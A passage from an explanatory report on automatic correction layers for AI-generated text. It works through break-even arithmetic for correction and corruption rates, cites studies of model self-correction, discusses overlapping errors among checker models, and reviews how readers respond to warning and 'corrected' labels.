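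The company's numbers also vary. Another version of the post, by Khalil in *Hardening The Shell*, dates the test to September to December 2025 and includes a chart in which hallucinations fall from 81,253 to 5,919, the same 92.7% reduction from a much smaller total. The post's text reports detected hallucinations in over 130,000 consultations, which would require at least that many hallucinations. The chart may cover only part of the test, but the post doesn't explain the discrepancy.

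TORTUS later gave more modest figures in a chapter it wrote for the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The chapter doesn't represent the position of the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. In real consultations, The Shell cut the unsupported share of a note's text from 3.0% to 1.0%. The share of notes with unsupported content that could influence a clinical decision fell from 39% to 17%, as judged by a language model. The samples and measures differ from those in the blog post, so the results aren't directly comparable.

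Any such rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three unnamed commercial scribes and found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of them. When they reviewed a sample again under different standards, the share ranged from 28% to 97%. Changing only the instructions to one AI reviewer raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A claim that 86% of notes are free of hallucinations therefore means little unless the company also publishes its standard.

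TORTUS's figures also don't measure what the notes lost. The chapter reports only precision, here the share of a note's text that the transcript or the clinician's added context supports. As with FactCorrector, deletions alone can raise precision. In the company's own example, a patient takes paracetamol "when needed", but the note gives the dose as 500 mg twice daily. The Shell's fastest mode deletes such passages without trying to repair them, which would remove the invented dose but might also remove the fact that the patient takes paracetamol.

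An AI checker would probably not detect the loss. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI checker on pairs of notes that differed by a single error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was a missing fact, which leaves no text to check, this fell to 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The results improved when a model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two best methods still found only 25% and 37% of the notes with a missing fact, and they wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes.

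## When does automatic correction remove more errors than it adds?

Whether a correction layer removes more errors than it adds depends on the quality of the original answers as well as on the layer. A correction layer that reduces the number of errors in a weak model's answers can therefore increase the number in a strong model's answers.

### The break-even condition

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates the net effect from three numbers:

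- p₀, the share of claims that are right before correction
- c, the correction rate
- γ, the corruption rate

Wrong claims make up 1 − p₀ of the total, and the layer repairs a share c of them. Right claims make up p₀, and the layer breaks a share γ of them. Therefore

change in accuracy = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This is simple bookkeeping. It holds exactly for any set of claims that somebody has judged before and after correction by the same standard. Accuracy rises if the first term is larger than the second, and dividing both by 1 − p₀ gives the break-even condition:

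c > γ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

The multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right claims for every wrong one. It rises steeply as answers get better.

| Right before correction | Right claims per wrong claim | Correction rate needed if γ is 1% | Highest γ that perfect repair could offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 3% | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 9% | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 19% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% | 1.0% |

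Automatic correction is harder to justify for more accurate models. If 95% of a model's claims are correct, a correction layer that turns more than 1 in 19 correct claims into errors lowers accuracy, even if it fixes every existing error.

### A filter that edits only what it flags

If a filter changes only flagged claims, each rate is the product of one number for the checker and one for the rewriter:

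c = recall × share of flagged errors that the rewriter fixes

γ = false-alarm rate × share of false alarms that the rewriter breaks

Suppose a filter examines 1,000 claims. Its checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones. Its rewriter fixes 70% of the wrong claims it receives and introduces errors into 20% of the right ones, which is close to what the cardiology audit found. The filter therefore fixes 56% of all wrong claims (c = 0.8 × 0.7) and makes 1% of all right claims wrong (γ = 0.05 × 0.2). The table shows the average result for a weaker and a stronger model.

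| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims before correction | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong claims fixed | 28 | 5.6 |
| Right claims flagged | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Right claims made wrong | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Wrong claims after correction | 31.5 | 14.3 |

The filter cuts the weaker model's errors by more than a third but raises the stronger model's by 43%, because the stronger model's answers contain fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct claims that the filter can make wrong. The filter removes more errors than it adds when more than about 17.5 of every 1,000 claims are wrong.

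On the stronger model's answers, the filter would barely reduce the number of errors even if it found and fixed all 10, because it would add 9.9 new ones. Halving the false alarms would leave about 9.4 errors, while perfect recall alone would leave 12.9.

The same condition applies to the flags alone. If a share P of the flags are correct, the filter comes out ahead when

P > share of false alarms broken ÷ (share of false alarms broken + share of errors fixed)

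Here the threshold is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. The filter's precision is 46% on the weaker model's answers and 14% on the stronger model's. An operator can therefore judge whether the filter helps by having people review a sample of its edits, without knowing how many errors the checker missed.

This shortcut fails if the rewriter also changes text that the checker didn't flag. If it made only one in 200 of the correct, unflagged claims wrong, it would add another 4.5 errors to the weaker model's answers, and a review of the flagged claims wouldn't find them.

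### Why total scores aren't enough

Two systems with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in how many errors they fix and how many they add. To count fixes and new errors separately, Reitich had a model solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solve each one again after reading another model's worked solution, and compared the two sets of answers. The models were Meta's Llama 3.2 and one from Mistral.

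| | Llama, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 419 of 500 (83.8%) | 173 of 500 (34.6%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 32 of 81 (40%) | 263 of 327 (80%) |
| Right answers broken | 114 of 419 (27%) | 10 of 173 (6%) |
| Right afterwards | 337 of 500 (67.4%) | 426 of 500 (85.2%) |

After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected two in five of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 correct answers to wrong ones, so its overall score fell by 16 points. Even correcting all 81 would not have made up for the new errors. Mistral ended up only slightly more accurate than Llama had been alone, so it may simply have adopted many of Llama's answers.

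Published studies often give only total scores before and after correction, without separate counts of the errors removed and added. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to solve 200 school maths problems, review its answers and solve the problems again. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one review and 178 after a second.

Reitich calculated from the first drop that GPT-4 broke eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine were wrong at first, so it repaired between 0 and 9 and broke between 8 and 17. Its corruption rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, but its correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Even at the lowest possible corruption rate, GPT-4 would have had to repair eight of its nine errors to break even.

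### Models revising their own answers

The study by Huang and colleagues became the standard evidence that models can't correct their own reasoning without outside help. When the researchers used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from revising right answers, its score rose to 195 instead of falling. This shows how much perfect error detection would help, but correction is unnecessary when the answer key is available.

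The researchers concluded that models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was right. Asking a model to review an answer could also push it to change that answer. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after it reviewed its answers once, probably because many of the wrong options looked relevant.

Newer models often do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, reasoning questions and word games. Averaged over the models, self-correction significantly improved the results on every test. The next table shows correction and corruption rates calculated from the study's paired results for the puzzles and questions. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions.

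| Model and test | Right before | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

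To solve the logic puzzles, a model must find a set of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions. Such a set can be very hard to find but is easy to check, which may explain why the models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on BBEH tasks that other language models had rated as easier to check.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam and still scored slightly higher, though the increase could be due to chance. It had eight wrong answers for every right one, so it needed to fix only about 10% of the wrong answers to make up for the right ones it lost. Many of its right answers may have been guesses, which would make it more likely to change them.

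Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently reached the same break-even condition as Reitich, but their results are less encouraging. Across three sets of questions, only three of seven models avoided losing accuracy when they revised repeatedly. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was among those that lost accuracy. A corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't.

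To test whether corruption caused the losses, Liu and Meng told GPT-4o mini to verify its answer before changing it. Its corruption rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of only 0.2.

The studies may disagree partly because their tests differ in difficulty. Most scores in Stav and colleagues' study started below 50%, where a model can make many right answers wrong and still improve its score by fixing more of the wrong ones. One of Liu and Meng's test sets is GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems on which GPT-4 already scored 95.5% in 2023.

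### Do stronger models fix fewer of their errors?

The break-even condition is harder for accurate models to meet, even if they repair errors as well as weaker models do. They may also repair a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) collected models' wrong answers to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked each model to check its own answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors fixed |
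|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (27%) |

Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. An arithmetic slip is easy to find on a second reading, but a model that misunderstood the problem will probably do so again.

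The evidence for this explanation is thin. DeepSeek's correction rate is based on only 30 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, which includes the other models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, so a model that misunderstood a problem may have misclassified its mistake too. All three models are now old.

Stav and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's strength and the share of its errors it fixed. On BBEH questions without answer options, Gemini 3 Pro fixed about 9% of its errors, while the four weaker models fixed 14% to 24%. On the multiple-choice questions it fixed 25%, near the top of the weaker models' range of 11% to 27%. It made few errors on the logic puzzles and fixed all of them. An operator can't assume that a stronger model will be worse at correction, but the errors it still makes could be unusually hard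 to fix.

### Telling a model that it is wrong

A checker's flag gives the rewriter outside information that a claim may be wrong, but this alone often isn't enough to find the right answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models four-option multiple-choice maths questions and then truthfully told each model whether its answer was right.

A model that guessed among the three answers it had not rejected would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was right 41% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B were right only 17% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

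The information was more useful for protecting right answers. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of the answers they were told were right, and for the weaker models this accounted for much of the gain in accuracy. A correction layer may therefore gain more from a checker that reliably identifies good text than from one that only flags bad text.

Models repair more faults when the feedback they get is more detailed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted faults in answers and asked models to improve them. The table shows how many more cases the models resolved with feedback than without it.

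| What the feedback contained | Additional cases resolved |
|---|---|
| Only that a problem existed | 3–10% |
| What the problem was | 6–17% |
| How to fix it | 9–32% |

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared retrying with feedback to retrying without it. Telling a model only "pass" or "fail" often helped no more than a fresh attempt, although it helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 with coding. Detailed criticism could help much more. On one set of specialist reasoning problems, models solved at most about 14% of the tasks in five independent attempts, but up to 50% in five attempts with written criticism after each failure.

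Models repaired far more faults when their critics knew the grading criteria. However, some revisions addressed every criticism and still failed because they broke something that had been right.

Showing a model its mistake can make it more likely to repeat the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that send commands to software tools. After a command failed, the models' most likely next output was the exact same command in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the attempt. Most of the effect came from having the failed command in the text, whatever the error message contained. A model rewriting a false sentence might similarly repeat its wording, though the experiment didn't test this.

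Finding an error's exact location is more useful, if the location is right. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models divide their reasoning into separate steps, find the first wrong one and resume from just before it. Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer if the text they kept was free of errors. In Li's experiment, the models had to rely on their own guesses about the location, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku fixed a smaller share of errors as a result. Li writes that using these guesses as hints hurt all three models, but the share DeepSeek fixed rose from 17% to 27%.

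### What happens after many rounds

Some filters check and rewrite an answer several times. If c and γ stay the same in every round, the accuracy p after one more round is

new p = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

Accuracy stops changing when the layer repairs as many claims as it breaks, so that (1 − p)c = pγ. Solving for p gives the long-run accuracy:

p = c/(c + γ)

For the invented filter, this is 0.56/0.57, or 98.2%, which is also its break-even point, at about 17.5 errors per 1,000 claims. Correction moves an answer's accuracy towards this level, so it improves only answers that start below it.

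| Rounds of correction | Weaker model: wrong claims per 1,000 | Stronger model: wrong claims per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 31.5 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 17.4 |

After enough rounds of correction, the initial quality of the answers stops mattering. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five rounds with eight models and eight sets of questions. They used the rates measured in one round to predict the scores in the others, and the predictions were close to the real scores. The models had no outside information and saw only their latest answer in each round.

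Constant rates are less plausible for a filter with a fixed checker. The checker missed 10 of the errors that remain after one round on the weaker model's answers. If it misses the same 10 every time, further rounds can't remove them. The checker may also flag the same correct claims again, giving the rewriter another chance to make them wrong.

Experiments with longer loops show that the rates can change. Samanta and colleagues let models decide after each round whether an answer still needed work. With each round, the models recognised as correct a smaller share of the right answers still in the loop. This is partly because accepted answers leave the loop, so the right answers that remain are ones the model has already doubted.

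Overall, the models corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and changed 3.9% of the right answers to wrong ones. These percentages refer to groups of different sizes, so whether correction fixes more answers than it breaks, as Samanta and colleagues conclude, depends on the model's initial accuracy. At these rates, correction raises accuracy only if the model starts below 10.8/(10.8 + 3.9), or about 73%. A model that started at 90% would lose accuracy.

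The effect of correction also depends on whether the model writes its answer freely or chooses from a list. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in both forms. Free-text answers improved quickly in the first one or two rounds, then often levelled off or got worse as the models changed more right answers to wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers changed less often, so the models kept most right answers but also most wrong ones. Filters edit free text, so the free-text results are more relevant to them.

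### From reasoning problems to source-based correction

The break-even condition applies to any correction, but the rates in these experiments don't apply directly to filters. A model that rechecks its maths usually has no new information, while a filter's rewriter may have a document that contains the right answer. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that correction works well when the model has reliable outside feedback. Correcting a wrong appeal deadline is probably more like correcting a logic puzzle than an exam answer, because the rewriter can check the deadline against the parking rules.

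But extra material can also lead a model to add more errors. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs, all of which already worked. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by the Mistral model. The test included no faulty programs, so it didn't measure whether the same material would help fix them.

The human review of FactCorrector gives a rough break-even point for source-based correction. The system corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims and lost 27.7% of the right ones. At those rates, it would lose more right claims than it fixed wrong ones whenever more than about 71% of the claims were right before correction. The reviewed answers were below that point, at about 66%, but the checked claims in the cardiology study were above it, at roughly 95%. The threshold is uncertain because the review covered only 30 answers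 and FactCorrector would probably edit less in better ones.

Rates can also change with the questions a filter handles. Reitich predicted how accurate models would be after reading another model's solution. When the mix of easy and hard arithmetic problems changed, predictions based on one overall pair of rates were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced the average error to 3.8 points. An operator whose assistant answers questions about both opening hours and appeal rights should therefore measure the rates separately for each topic.

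Whatever the topic, the rates must measure truth, not agreement with a source that may be out of date.

### When some errors matter more than others

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. Let B be the benefit of removing an average error, H the harm of adding one and K the cost of running the layer per claim. Correction is then worthwhile if

(1 − p₀)cB − p₀γH > K

If running costs are negligible, the hypothetical filter is worth using on the weaker model's answers as long as a new error does less than 2.9 times the harm of the average error it removes. For the filter to be worth using on the stronger model's answers, a new error must do less than 57% of the harm of the average error removed.

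New errors can easily be worse than old ones. Suppose the town's assistant tells a resident that she has 10 days to appeal when she has 14. This may make her hurry, but she can still appeal. If a filter changes a correct 14 days to 28, she may miss the deadline and lose her right to appeal. A user who knows that the system checks its answers may also be less likely to look up the deadline herself.

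Correction can also be worthwhile when it adds more errors than it removes. For example, a hospital might accept several slightly wrong publication dates in exchange for removing one dangerous drug dose. Averaging the harm across all errors would hide this difference, so the operator needs to count serious and minor errors separately.

Deleting a true claim does a different kind of harm from making it false. If the invented filter deleted every flagged claim in the weaker model's answers, only 10 errors would remain instead of 31.5, but 47.5 true claims would disappear. That could be worthwhile for a list of optional reading, but not for a list of a patient's allergies.

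Running costs matter most when there are few errors to remove. Correction reduces the weaker model's errors by 18.5 per 1,000 claims. If the checker cost $8.93 per 1,000 claims, as GPT-6 Astra did in the comparison with Jev, each error removed, net of those added, would cost about 48 cents plus the cost of rewriting. On the stronger model's answers, the operator would pay the same amount for checking and end up with more errors.

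## Can a second checker or a human reader catch what the filter gets wrong?

A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose each checker misses 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so only 1% of false claims reach the user. If both miss the same claims, 10% still get through.

The result also depends on what the filter does when the checkers disagree. The table assumes that each checker also flags 5% of true claims.

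| Rule | Independent errors: misses | Independent errors: false alarms | Identical errors: misses | Identical errors: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either checker flags the claim | 1% | 9.75% | 10% | 5% |
| Act only if both flag it | 19% | 0.25% | 10% | 5% |

A filter that rewrites only the claims both checkers flag would leave almost all true claims unchanged, but it would miss nearly twice as many false ones as a single checker. If both checkers make the same errors, using two is no better than using one.

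### How much checkers' errors overlap

Real checkers fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both miss:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If each checker misses 10%, the formula gives 1% + (9% × ρ).

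Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same claims and used linear probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. If two checkers each miss 10%, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut shared misses only from 4.2% to 3.3%. A more accurate second checker could help more. If it missed 5%, shared misses would fall to 2.9% even at a correlation of 0.36.

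Two checkers from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, slightly more than the 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two checkers share a developer is a poor guide to how well they complement each other.

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Other good models may therefore be likely to share the mistakes that remain in the best models.

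Multiple-choice questions can exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because one tempting option may attract every model that doesn't know the answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested models on natural language inference, the kind of judgement that support checkers make. Nine models from seven families judged pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

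Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are debatable. But the models' errors also overlapped heavily on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors, even though they come from different companies.

### Why adding more checkers helps less and less

A large panel can contain surprisingly little independent information. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that k models are worth from the average correlation between their errors, r:

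effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel did worse than its best member on two of the three sets of sentences, and at most 0.2 percentage points better on the third. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often rejected it.

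Panels can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, estimates that its 21 judging set-ups were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each individual set-up.

Running checks one after another has a similar limit. The first check removes the easy errors, which leaves mostly hard ones for later checks. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates the effect for an invented system in which half the answers are wrong at first. Each check misses 30% of wrong answers and passes every right one. The table shows the share of wrong answers among those that pass every check.

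| Number of checks | If errors are independent | If errors have a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

An operator who assumed that the checks make errors independently would underestimate the errors left after five checks by a factor of about 20. If some wrong answers fool every checker of a given kind, adding more checkers of that kind can't remove them. When checkers also reject right answers, which the table ignores, adding more can eventually lower the share of right answers among those that pass.

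Checkers that run different software can still make the same mistakes if they use the same information. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that checked seven published counts from a satellite catalogue. The programs used different programming languages and data structures but agreed on all seven counts. Three of the counts were wrong, one by a factor of more than four, because both programs relied on the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes. Similarly, ten checkers that read the town hall's outdated parking rules could all reject the correct appeal fee.

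Detection methods that use different information can still miss the same errors. *DECK* (2026) reports that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, the claims it confidently invents can simultaneously get past methods that examine its outputs, methods that examine its internal workings, and checks by a judging model.

### Is a model more lenient with its own answers?

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about medical images and had each model check its own answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. To test whether the models would accept almost any answer, the researchers also gave every model wrong answers from all six, without naming the source. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts half of the others' wrong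 answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

Even when the proposed answer was hidden and the model had to solve the problem again, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. These were fairly small models on a hard visual task, so a text checker with a clear grounding document may accept far fewer errors.

The pattern also appears in text. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested models on maths, logic and factual questions. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family than the model that wrote the answer, and least when a model checked itself. Models better at solving the problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

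Only some models favour their own answers. After adjusting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the author's name reduced the bias by only about 8%. The models seem to prefer the kind of answer they would write themselves.

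It is less clear whether a model checks its work better in a new conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors appear to come from someone else. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between reviews in the original conversation and reviews in a new one.

Song planted 150 errors in 30 Claude Opus 4.6 outputs (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by the same model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer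 than the original model.

An operator choosing a second checker should first compare the candidates' accuracy on its own traffic. If they are similarly accurate, it should prefer one from a different model family than the model that wrote the text. The checker that approves corrections should also be a different model from the one that makes them, or it may approve too many false rewrites.

The best test is to count the false claims that both checkers accept, which requires people to label the claims as true or false. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute, in which the operator gives both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "An appeal costs more than £10" and "An appeal costs £10 or less". If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The test can't detect a shared error if both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

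### People as the second check

People's errors may overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A human reader could therefore catch errors that several models share, but only by checking the answer.

Many human readers don't catch false statements. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a model that researchers had supplied with plausible false information. Participants who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs and accepted false statements even after hesitating.

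Experts can miss errors too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who reviewed answers to scholarly questions rarely noticed false citation details. One happened to catch some because they were in the expert's own name. When given a list of error types to look for, five of the experts found citation errors.

Readers answer questions about a summary much more accurately when they can check the source quickly. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested summaries in which each phrase linked to the matching passage in the source. When a summary contained a hallucination, people answered questions about the content correctly 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without them. People with the links also took about a minute less per question. Those without links were just as confident in their answers, so a reader's confidence doesn't show that they caught the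 errors.

### What readers infer from unmarked text

A filter that flags doubtful claims may make readers trust the remaining ones more. This concern comes from research on news headlines. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Implied Truth Effect* that readers who see warnings on some false headlines may assume that fact-checkers have approved the rest. In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. Warnings slightly lowered the ratings of the marked headlines and raised those of the unmarked ones by about a third as much. Of the participants asked about unmarked headlines, 21.5% thought someone had checked and verified them.

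The second experiment used a more obvious "FALSE" stamp, and 1,568 people chose which headlines they would consider sharing. The table shows the percentage of headlines they chose.

| Headline | When no headlines had labels | When three-quarters of false headlines had a "FALSE" stamp |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

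The warnings still did more good than harm overall, reducing willingness to share false headlines from 29.8% to about 21%. But they would increase the sharing of false headlines if fewer than about 32% of those headlines had a stamp and both effects stayed the same size. That threshold is rough, because readers would probably infer less from a missing stamp if they knew checks were rare. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped most true headlines "TRUE", the implied truth effect disappeared, because readers could tell checked headlines from unchecked ones.

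In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested flags on AI answers. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents, using AI answers that sometimes contained hallucinations. They could open the source documents but had only five minutes for each set of three questions.

| What the reader saw | Correct quiz answers |
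|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Two colours and short explanations | 86.9% |

Highlights clearly helped, but adding explanations had no measurable extra benefit. Readers still tended to rank the version with explanations as the most useful, so asking users which design they prefer is a poor way to find out which one helps them.

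In this experiment, the checker highlighted all 104 bad sentences, along with 19 good ones. Readers never saw an unmarked hallucination, so the experiment couldn't reveal an implied truth effect. Quiz accuracy was lower in a small follow-up with deliberately wrong labels, so readers may do worse with a less reliable checker.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various confidence labels, sources or neither. The labels and sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured people's impressions, not how many errors they caught. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy but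 didn't improve their decisions. If the scores are accurate, a reader who sees five answers scored at 80% can expect about one to be wrong but can't tell which from the scores.

Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but also more likely to reject correct ones.

### Does a "corrected" label give false reassurance?

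Labeling an answer "checked" or "corrected" might discourage readers from checking it themselves. None of these experiments tested such a label on AI answers, but one of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed described the risk. She took a very confident answer to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

Corrected claims may need more checking than unedited ones, so readers could miss errors if they take "corrected" to mean "safe". In the break-even calculation, the invented filter edited 87.5 of every 1,000 claims by the weaker model. After correction, 21.5 of these were still wrong or had become wrong, about one in four. Only 10 of the 912.5 unedited claims were wrong, about one in 90.

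People usually defend imperfect checks as better than none. That is a fair answer to critics who objected that Microsoft's feature couldn't eliminate hallucinations, and the experiments with highlights support it. For automatic editing, the argument holds only if the editing removes more errors than it adds and readers don't become too careless.

The invented filter cuts the weaker model's errors by 37%. If readers had been catching more than 37% of the errors themselves and stopped checking because of the label, more errors would get past them than before. In *Traceable Text*, readers without links answered only one in eight of the hallucination questions correctly, so readers like them would lose little by not checking. Readers with links answered 70% correctly, and if a label persuaded them to stop using the links, the additional errors they missed could outnumber those the filter removes.

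### Silent and visible correction

Silent correction, as in Microsoft's feature, shows only the final text. If it changed a correct "two weeks to appeal" to "28 days", which is the deadline for paying, the resident would have no reason to doubt it. A visible correction could read "28 days (changed from two weeks)" and quote the rule "Pay within 28 days." She could then see that the rule is about payment, or at least that there are two possible deadlines and she should ask which is right.

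Visible edits also show readers which claims to check. On the weaker model's answers, the edited claims make up less than 9% of the text but contain 68% of the remaining errors. If the corrections were silent, a reader would have to check every claim to find the same errors. She also wouldn't know that the assistant had made several mistakes in the same answer, so she might not think to distrust the rest.

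Silent deletion can also raise trust. Warren and colleagues cite research in which removing false information from AI answers made users trust the answers more. That extra trust is justified if the deletion made the answer more accurate, but the reader can't tell whether it did.

Showing every edit clutters the answer with changes that may not matter, and a reader in a hurry may remember the false version. The experiments with highlights and links suggest that readers can use visible evidence well, but they didn't compare silent corrections with visible ones, so the size of the benefit of showing edits is unknown.

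When a filter removes harmful content, such as somebody's address, showing the original would defeat the purpose. The filter can still show a notice that it removed an address.

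## How can a correction layer be built to do less damage?

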